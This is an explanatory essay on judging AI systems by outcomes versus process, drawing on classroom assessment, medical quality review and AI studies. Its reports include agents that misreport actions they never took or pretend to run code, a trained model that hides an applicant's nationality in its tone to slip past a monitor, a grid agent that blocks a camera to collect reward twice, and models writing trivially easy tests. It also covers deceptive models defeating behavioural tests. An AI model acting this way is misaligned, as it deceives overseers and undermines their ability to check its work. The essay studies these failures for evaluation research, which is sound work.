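# Process-based and outcome-based evaluation of AI systems, and methods borrowed from human assessment

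## Judging the result and judging the way it was reached

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and scoring how it does on them. Outcome evaluation judges the system only by its final answer or the state it leaves behind. Process evaluation judges how the system reached that result, based on its actions, written reasoning, internal computation or training. Teachers and doctors had to choose between the two long before there were AI systems to evaluate, and many of the methods for judging process come from the assessment of people.

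A school exercise shows the difference. A pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, and gets 1/4, which is right. She strikes out the 3s in 13/39 in the same way and gets 1/9, but the answer is 1/3. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which this method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The last digit on top matches the first digit below in 360 such fractions that contain no zeros, and her method gives the wrong answer for 356 of them. She would still get full marks on a test made up of the other four. Her answer of 1/4 is correct, but the marker has no reason to expect her next answer to be correct too.

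Seeing the working also doesn't guarantee that anyone will object to it. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once "simplified" 64/16 this way in front of his students. A minute passed before one of them protested.

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a real pupil comparable to the invented one with the sixes. Benny, aged twelve, was in a programme that moved pupils on once they scored 80 percent or better on a test, which an aide marked against a key. His teacher counted him among her best pupils in mathematics. When Erlwanger talked with him, Benny revealed that he converted fractions to decimals by adding the top to the bottom, so that 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. When he added or multiplied decimals, he counted the digits after the decimal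 points in the question and put that many after the point in his answer. This method correctly gives 0.35 for 0.7 × 0.5, but it also gives 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4.

The case of Benny, a single boy, shows that a child can reach correct answers through a faulty procedure, but not how often this happens. Mitchell and Clarke (2004), in *When is three quarters three quarters*, interviewed twelve children about fractions and again found some who did this. The study of Benny still became a standard reference. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, sorted 311 citations of the study by purpose and found that 79 used it to support the claim that correct answers do not imply understanding.

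A process can be sound or unsound and a result right or wrong, and all four pairings occur. Schroders' *Distinguishing between skill and luck in investment* credits the two-by-two table to the behavioural scientists J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker. Filled in with fractions, it looks like this:

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Divides 16 and 64 by 16, writes 1/4 | Sets out to divide 13 and 39 by 13, slips, writes 1/4 |
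| **Unsound process** | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64, writes 1/4 | Strikes out the 3s in 13/39, writes 1/9 |

Outcome evaluation can distinguish good results from bad ones, but it can't show whether the method was sound. In arithmetic, a good method rarely produces a wrong answer, because only a slip can spoil it. In investment or medicine, careful decisions turn out badly more often because chance also affects the result.

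### Agents, and who marks them

A language model is a program that has learned from a great mass of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. It calls a tool, reads what comes back, picks its next move and carries on until it stops. The full record of one run, with every message, tool call and tool output, is a trajectory. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare one system with another. Usage is loose here: some people say "benchmark" for a single evaluation and keep "evaluation" for the whole business of testing, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. (NAAIMES is a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.)

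An agent's outcome is what it actually did, which may differ from what it reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Many agent benchmarks check the outcome this way. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of model judges, lists several, including τ-bench, which simulates customer service and compares the final state of a database with the correct one.

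An outcome check catches more when it covers more of the final state. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, describes an agent that reports the correct figure while silently altering the data table it worked on. This run passes if the check covers only the figure, but fails if the check also covers the table, without anyone reading the agent's steps.

Ordinary code, people, or a model judge (a language model acting as the rater) can do the marking. Code costs little to run and gives repeatable results, but it can reject correct answers over small differences in form. In Anthropic's example, a rigid marking script for the benchmark CORE-Bench rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Benny had the same complaint about his answer key, which accepted only one of 2/4 and 1/2 although he knew they were equal. A model judge can mark free text, usually with a rubric,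 which is a written list of criteria with levels or points for the rater to apply. It can also give different verdicts on the same work, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators often have little choice but to use a model judge for trajectories, because a single run can be longer than a novel.

### The four cases in agents' work

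Three of the four corners turn up in a single question from a small study. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, asked agents for the total points that drivers over 28 scored in a particular Formula 1 race, which the agents first had to identify from a famous radio message. A model judge then went down a list of twelve expected steps. The agents ran on three OpenAI models from 2025:

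- GPT-4.1 got the right answer, 46, and followed every step but one, for 84 points out of 100 on process.
- GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 on process, the highest of the three, but made a reasoning error over the drivers and got the total wrong.
- o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, invented the next race, pretended to run code and got the total wrong.

An evaluator with only the answers would put GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini in the same bin.

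The remaining case, a right result from an unsound process, worries evaluators most. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call it "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, then had a model judge examine the runs that the benchmark had passed. Between 27 and 78 percent of those successes, depending on model and domain, contained at least one violation, such as breaking the company's policy, misquoting it to the customer or claiming an action the agent never took. The definition is broad, since one unanswered customer question is enough to disqualify a run, and the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models under test. The upper figure therefore reflects the strictness of the standard as much as the frequency of misbehavior. The team also read 131 cases by hand, and it seems safe to conclude that a good share of passing runs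 contain some fault.

"Sound" can mean two things here. It can mean that the method is valid, so that it would give right results on other tasks of the same kind, or that the agent followed a prescribed procedure. GPT-4.1 skipped the required step of adding up the points with a code interpreter. It added five small numbers correctly without one, so it broke the protocol but made no error in arithmetic. In other tasks the procedure matters for its own sake. An agent that refunds the right customer without checking her identity has done something wrong even though the money reached the right account. Anthropic warns against marking agents on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Marking the outcome can cause the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the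 airline's policy that left the customer better off.

### What "process" refers to

An AI system's "process" can mean any of four things, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

Process most often means an agent's visible actions, such as the pages it opened, the commands it ran, and the messages it sent. Anyone with the log can inspect these, and sometimes a program can score them. *GroundEval* (2026) uses only observable traces, so that no score depends on whether a model's account of its own thinking is true. A rater still has to interpret the log. It may show that the agent called the right tool with the right inputs, even though the agent then quoted the customer a different price from the one the tool returned. Cao and colleagues therefore separate the trajectory, a sequence of events, from the procedure, which includes how the events fit together. Their raters compare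 what the agent read with what it told the customer, what it claimed to have done with what it did, and both its words and its actions with the policy.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It resembles a pupil's written working, but the resemblance may mislead because the model can reach its answer by a different route from the one the text describes. *GroundEval* cites research showing that this happens. However, *trajectory-judge* cites work in which monitors that read the chain of thought far outperformed monitors that saw only actions and outputs. These findings are compatible, because the text can reveal useful information even when it misstates the reasons for an answer.

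Internal computation, the arithmetic that turns the model's input into its output, underlies both. Nobody can work out what it is from a diagram of the system. Ought, a research organisation, illustrated this in a 2022 essay using the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. Training adjusted all of MuZero's parts together to maximise reward, so its "dynamics network" need not contain anything a chess player would recognise as the dynamics of chess, even though it looks like a model of how the game unfolds.

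Finally, "process" can refer to how developers trained the system. For example, developers building a program that answers questions from the web can train one network to go from question to answer, adjusting it until the answers score well. Or they can train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and condense them, each on human examples of that step. Ought calls the single network outcome-based and the chain of separate ones process-based, with most real systems somewhere in between. Both programs might answer a given question in the same words, and their trajectories would not show how they were trained.

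Evaluating a finished system differs from giving it feedback while it learns, because a score that developers use as a reward changes the system. It may change the system towards whatever the rater fails to notice, which is one form of reward hacking (scoring well by a route the evaluator did not intend). A rater who misses one fault in ten can therefore be good enough for evaluation, provided the evaluator knows the error rate, but still work poorly in training. For this reason, results from training need careful handling as evidence about evaluation. Research on mathematics that *trajectory-judge* summarises found that feedback on each step trained better verifiers, which are models that check solutions, than feedback on final answers did. This supports using step judgements in training, but it does not establish whether a process score for a finished model gives an evaluator any information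 that the model's results did not.

### The same line in health care

Medical researchers debated the same question in the 1960s. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) sorted the ways of judging care into three kinds. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. Process is what doctors do for the patient, from taking a history to justifying a treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

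Donabedian's objections to judging care by outcomes still hold. Many things besides care decide whether a patient recovers, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a death rate can show that a hospital does badly without showing where the fault lies. Outcomes also reflect both how much medicine can achieve and how well a particular doctor applied it, when the assessor may only want to know the second. He still considered outcomes "the ultimate validators" of quality, and thought process judgements "less stable and less final", though sometimes closer to the question of whether doctors were practising medicine properly. He also doubted that process and outcome could be sharply separated, since care is a chain in which each end is the means to another. The same is true of an agent's work, where confirming the customer's identity is a result of one step and a precondition of the next.

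One of the four meanings of "process" in AI is the way a system was trained. This is closer to what Donabedian called structure than to what he called process, because it resembles a doctor's qualifications. Assessors who rely on structure assume that good arrangements lead to good care, and Donabedian noted that there was often little evidence for this.

Donabedian's assessors worked mostly from clinical records, so it was unclear whether they were rating the care or the record. A good doctor may keep poor notes, and notes may be false. The investigator Lembcke re-examined a hospital where the pathologist had reported a certain abnormality of the womb in 60 to 65 percent of the tissue samples from one operation, and put the true figure between 5 and 8 percent. A physician who reasoned well from those reports would have followed a sound process but, because of the pathologist's error, treated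 many women for a condition they did not have. Donabedian was willing to say that such a physician performed well, if the assessor was interested in the logic of the decisions.

### Four terms from measurement

Four terms from human testing are essential here. An item is one question or task in a test. A construct is an ability or trait that the test is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Reliability is how consistent a measurement remains when the rater, the occasion or the items change. Validity is how well the evidence supports the interpretation of a score.

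Reliability is a practical concern with agents even when the marking is exact, because the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. Validity is harder to secure, and a test can give consistent results without it. A pupil who simplifies fractions by cancelling matching digits will score 100 percent every time she is tested on 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Those scores don't show that she can simplify fractions, because the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

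## The argument for judging process, premise by premise

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the case for judging process in a 2022 essay, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wrote mainly about how developers should build and train AI systems, but most of their reasons apply to evaluation as well. Their argument has four premises:

1. For some tasks, nobody can check the outcome in time.
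2. A system can score well on an outcome measure without doing what people wanted.
3. A system that follows a process people understand is safer in situations it has not met before.
4. Whichever approach developers adopt first tends to stay.

A fifth reason, which isn't in the essay, is statistical. Showing from results alone that a failure is rare takes a very large number of tests.

### Results that come too late

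Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind tasks such as setting policy or forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades, where outcome data is expensive or impossible to get. People already trust process when outcome data is lacking. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists can't directly confirm the age of the earliest stone tools, so they date them by reasoning about the surrounding sediment.

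One reader of the essay objected that nobody has laid out the right processes for AI systems to follow. This matters because confidence in a process can depend on earlier outcomes. The telescope's engineers trusted its modules largely because similar hardware had worked before, but a forecaster looking thirty years ahead has far fewer earlier outcomes to rely on. Ought's answer is to break the long task into short ones that people can judge now. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can't observe the long-term effect in advance, but can check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its subjects were similar to that person.

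Judging a step can require knowing the whole project, though. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes (2023) imagines an AI system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper the steel. The proposal may be excellent, but an auditor can't tell it from a thousand similar ones without understanding the design so far, and in the extreme case she would have to redo the project herself. Byrnes was analysing the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea and set Ought's aside, but an auditor would face this difficulty under either.

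AI research is a task with no ready outcome check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power to produce a publishable paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

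No automatic score could have replaced those authors, because no metric measures whether a researcher chose good hypotheses or gave up on a bad one in time. Anonymous peer review would also have been a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances.

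The graders still judged an outcome, since they graded finished papers. The task lacked a quick, cheap check that didn't depend on a few experts, and Ought's premise is more convincing in that narrower form. It is also hard to grade a research result without grading the method. David Africa, one of the graders, called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre". Another, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

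The logs contained details missing from the papers. The agent working on Nguyen's question considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A model that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

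The study covers two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team disclosed this and released the reviews.

### Scoring well without doing the task

Ought worries that outcome measures don't fully distinguish things that are good from things that seem good. If tampering with a sensor raises the score more easily than doing the work, a capable enough system will eventually tamper with the sensor. Agents already cheat on tests in simpler ways, as a later section describes.

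But a process rating is also a score, and Byrnes expects that rewarding a system for steps that look good to an auditor would train it to manipulate the auditor. Its explanations would become more elaborate, and would turn into disinformation wherever the auditor couldn't check them. Karnofsky replies, and Byrnes agrees, that overselling a proposal is much less dangerous than actions such as acquiring money or influence in the real world. This may reassure someone worried about catastrophe, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know how good the work is.

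Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method built on this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions, and the two methods differ in what each action is chosen to maximise:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards.
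- MONA: the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval of a step on how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Ordinary training rewards a step that sets up a later cheat when the cheat succeeds, whereas MONA rewards it only if the overseer thinks it is a good step.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. A model judge rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model, which received the same step-by-step rewards, earned less in total but wrote better code, so choosing between the two models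 by training reward would have meant picking the worse one.

The second experiment involved loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score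 barely moved, and it did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

The monitor was a process check, and it passed a model that was breaking the rule. Penalising the model for mentioning nationality may not have caused the concealment, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions and the model still encoded nationality in the tone.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

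MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on real consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model again covertly encoded the applicant's nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers.

A MONA system will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, and it won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see why they're good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. Byrnes expects advanced systems trained this way to lose so much performance that he doubts they could get anything significant done. The MONA experiments are too limited to show whether he is right, because the language-model tasks had only two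 steps and the longer task was a toy problem.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, since a system with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once by then. The calculation is short:

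(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, she needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day would fail a hundred times a day. For long tasks, running 30,000 trials is also impractical. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed, model usage alone could cost $90 million, and experts would then have to grade 30,000 papers.

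Reading trajectories can help when a rare failure has a more common cause. If an agent skips the identity check on 1 refund in 100, and 1 in 100 of those customers is an impostor, the agent pays an impostor once in 10,000 refunds. An evaluator who looks only at where the money went needs to check about 30,000 refunds for a 95 percent chance of seeing this. One who reads the trajectories has the same chance of seeing a skipped check after about 300. However, she has to know that skipping the check is dangerous, and she will learn little from 300 trajectories about a failure that has no visible warning sign.

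The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Whether understanding makes a system safer

Optimising a system for results in one set of situations does not guarantee how it will behave in others. Ought hopes that people who know what each part of a system does, and why it should work, can predict more of its behaviour.

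One commenter doubted that this holds for complicated systems. He thought he could better predict the failures of a machine-learning system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He also thought it would be easier to search automatically for inputs that break the learned system. He suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome well. His example shows that a system can be hard for anyone to understand as a whole even when people wrote every step.

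Byrnes makes a different objection, about a scheme in which an AI system thinks, prints a proposed step for people to audit, and then carries it out. He distinguishes the plan, which is what the developers do during training, from the hope that the printout describes the only process that matters. The system may have spent five hours thinking where nobody could see.

Byrnes is especially concerned about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training rewards but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. Auditors approve steps partly because they expect good consequences, so a system could do well in audits by aiming for certain consequences. Training would reinforce that aim as long as it matched the auditors' judgements. In an unfamiliar situation the two might stop matching, too late for anyone to correct the system. Ought would limit unobserved computation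 between steps. Byrnes accepts that this would ease his concern, but thinks the system would then be too weak to be very useful. They disagree largely about how finely one can divide difficult thinking before it stops working.

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Evan Hubinger, 2023) proposes that evaluators directly test whether developers know what sort of model they have and why their training produced it. The more capable the model, the more understanding developers would have to demonstrate. Hubinger's reason is that a deceptive model would try to defeat any test of its behaviour, so detecting deception might be harder than training a model that isn't deceptive.

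He would keep behavioural tests alongside this. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he argued that such tests are probably adequate for measuring capabilities, because developers can reveal a hidden ability by training the model on the task. A model that only pretends to have good values already gives the answers that training rewards, so further training has nothing to correct.

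Hubinger wanted a test that accepts any route to understanding and demands enough of it to catch dangerous failures. He considered three candidates and found them all inadequate:

- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by altering what the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by claiming that every part of the network matters. Redwood, a research group, was experimenting with penalties for larger explanations, which would make that answer costly.
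- Auditing games ask people to tell models apart using tools for inspecting them. They measure how good the tools are, and leave open how well anyone understands a particular model.
- Prediction tests ask developers to forecast how their model will behave in new situations. A developer could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either.

In later comments, Hubinger suggested asking developers to fix a fault only by removing training data, which would show that they knew where the fault came from. He granted that actually retraining a large model this way would be too expensive. He identified something that tests of behaviour can't supply, but evaluators can't use his proposal until someone works out what would count as a pass.

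### Which approach takes hold

Ought considered the choice urgent because developers can almost always raise a system's score by training all its parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, and this is hard to reverse. A system built from understandable parts might also stay that way, if one part reviewed proposed changes and rejected any that blurred the others' roles. A commenter asked why the people running such a system would include that check when they would be under strong pressure to train for results.

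The same commenter thought that separate parts might be cheaper. The maker of a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, each shared with many other products, for much less than it would cost to train one network for everything. Another reader pointed out that companies have their own reasons to worry about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The history that Stuhlmüller and Byun recount supports the sceptic's view. In both computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced the earlier structured ones. In 2022 they could still say that process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning. By January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that developers were increasingly training language-model systems with reinforcement learning over many steps.

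Evaluators are less constrained than developers because they can add a process rating to any system whose logs they can read. But they could still get stuck with a bad standard. Hubinger feared that if models came to be considered safe once they passed an outside auditor's behavioural tests, laboratories would have little reason to check for deception in other ways.

### People who must answer for their process

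Psychologists have compared people who expect to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) with people who answer only for how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed the experiments, most of which favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events people called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time. They suggested that answering for outcomes adds stress without showing people how to do better. Other experiments found that people who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects.

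Patil and colleagues found two problems with this work. Most experimenters deliberately did not tell the process groups which methods the evaluator considered good, so participants had to think carefully about anything they might need to defend. Employees usually know which methods their employer approves of and can simply follow them. The process groups also generally expected an interview about their thinking, while many people in the outcome groups were only offered money for accuracy, so part of the benefit could come from being treated as someone worth listening to.

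The advantage also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability improved judgements in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage didn't extend to complex ones in which the cues had to be considered together. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found no such advantage in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

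A much larger test took place in 2014 and 2015, during a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers gave 1,850 people the same training and randomly assigned them to be judged on process, accuracy or both. Over ten months the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons. The organisers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on both scored 0.30, and the group judged on process scored 0.33.

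The difference in accuracy is modest, and a better process score might have reversed it. But this score included habits that had predicted accuracy in the past, and people who aimed for a high score still forecast less accurately than people who aimed for accuracy. This is mainly a warning about training models on process scores, because rating a finished model doesn't change it.

### What outcomes have in their favour

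People care about process largely because they care about results. A patient wants to recover, and a client wants software that works. People also use results to find out which processes work. The tournament's organisers selected habits by looking at past accuracy, and Farquhar and colleagues knew that the MONA model was the better programmer because its code passed the tests they had held back. Both needed a trustworthy outcome measure before they could tell how useful a process judgement was.

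Outcome evaluation also leaves room for methods that no reviewer foresaw. Patil and colleagues report that defenders of outcome accountability fear process rules will turn into rituals, with employees excusing poor results by saying they followed best practice. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who were held accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them. They take this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for something better, although they may not find it.

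In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Experts said of AlphaGo's style that if they had played such moves as students, "our teachers would slap our wrists". A rater scoring the 37th move when it was played would probably have marked it down. In Go, the final score can show that the rater was wrong, because the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the score may be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or could be exploiting the error, and a human overseer may be unable to tell which.

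## Correct answers and correct steps in mathematics

Process ratings should work at least as well in mathematics as anywhere else, because a rater can judge each step by checking whether it follows from the earlier ones. In Go, a rater may have to wait until the end of the game to learn whether a strange move was good.

### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The comparison used GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems for which a model gives the wrong number. Reasoning error is the share of the model's correct answers that come with at least one wrong step. To measure reasoning error, raters looked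 for the first step that stated something false or that a solver would have to undo to reach the solution.

The researchers trained the same base model in two ways. One version wrote 96 solutions to each practice problem and trained on those with the correct final answer, regardless of the steps. The other learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and submitted one that reached the most common answer.

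- The version trained on answers had a final-answer error of 23.5 percent and a reasoning error of 19.8 percent.
- The version trained on written solutions had a final-answer error of 22.3 percent and a reasoning error of 11.4 percent.

The two give almost the same share of correct answers, 76.5 and 77.7 percent. When only correct answers with sound steps are counted, the shares fall to about 61 and 69 percent, and the gap grows from 1.2 points to more than seven.

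The reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and average the verdicts of two raters who often disagreed. For the version trained on answers, both raters found a mistake in 7.9 percent of the solutions and at least one did in 31.7 percent, so they disagreed about nearly a quarter of the solutions, even though the problems were school arithmetic. The corresponding figures for the other version are 4.8 and 18.0 percent, so fewer of its solutions had mistakes in their steps by either measure.

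Raters might disagree about a model's solution that Uesato and colleagues selected because it was bad. The problem was to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but between these steps it wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". A rater following the arithmetic might accept this step, but one reading the sentence would not.

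### Choosing among solutions by their steps

A process reward model estimates how likely each step of a solution is to be correct. To build one, researchers collect solutions from a language model, have people mark the steps, and train a second model to predict the marks. An outcome reward model learns only from whether each solution reached the right answer. Either kind of reward model can help with a new problem. A language model writes many solutions, the reward model ranks them, and the top-ranked one is used as the answer.

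In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI did this on a much larger scale, with harder problems from the MATH dataset. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, in most of the work, stopped at the first negative one. They mostly saw solutions with wrong answers that the current scorer rated highly, because those were the most informative to correct. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

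The score for a whole solution is the estimated probability that every step is correct, which Lightman and colleagues calculated by multiplying the step scores:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77. If one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.16, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Longer solutions also score lower, even when each step is just as good. Twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36, which is less than the 0.41 for a five-step solution with one step at 0.5 and the rest at 0.95.

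For each of 500 test problems, Lightman and colleagues had both scorers choose from 1,860 solutions. The step scorer chose one with the right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, and the answer scorer for 72.4 percent. The most common answer was correct for 69.6 percent. Because the two scorers were trained on different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with small models all trained on the same ones, which the large step scorer labelled in place of people. Training on steps still gave better results.

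These are all final-answer results. Lightman and colleagues didn't measure how often the chosen solutions contained a wrong step, so their work shows that judging steps helps to find right answers, but gives no reasoning error to set beside them. Uesato and colleagues measured both when they used scorers to choose among their 96 solutions:

| Model trained on | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
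|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The answer scorer reduced reasoning error almost as much as the step scorer, although it was not trained on step labels. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise sound steps more easily than to work out the answer internally. They warn against expecting the same result in other domains, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

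### Finding the first wrong step

A scorer can be good at picking solutions and still be poor at locating mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with 3,400 solutions by twelve openly available models. The grader must identify the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is unclear whether valid algebra on a wrong value counts as correct.

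One of the problems asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ always equals cos (180° − θ), which wrongly turns 208° into −28°. The correct answer is 152. A grader passes this item only by identifying the step that uses the false rule.

The ProcessBench score, called F1, combines the grader's accuracy on faulty solutions, a, with its accuracy on sound ones, b:

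F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that approves every solution finds no errors, so its F1 score is 0. On the hardest set of problems, Llama-3.3-70B found the first error in 28.2 percent of faulty solutions and approved 90.5 percent of sound ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 43.0, well below their plain average of 59.

To get reliable labels, Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level mathematics and kept adding annotators, up to five, until three agreed. They discarded about 30 percent of the solutions because no three did. The labels showed how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step:

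- 3.5 percent on the school problems of GSM8K
- 18.8 percent on MATH
- 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench
- 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, also a set of Olympiad-level problems

These rates describe models from 2024, and a "wrong" step could be one that only left out a necessary justification. The rise with difficulty still matters because a right answer was good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems, but on the hardest ones the reasoning behind it was about as likely to be flawed as sound.

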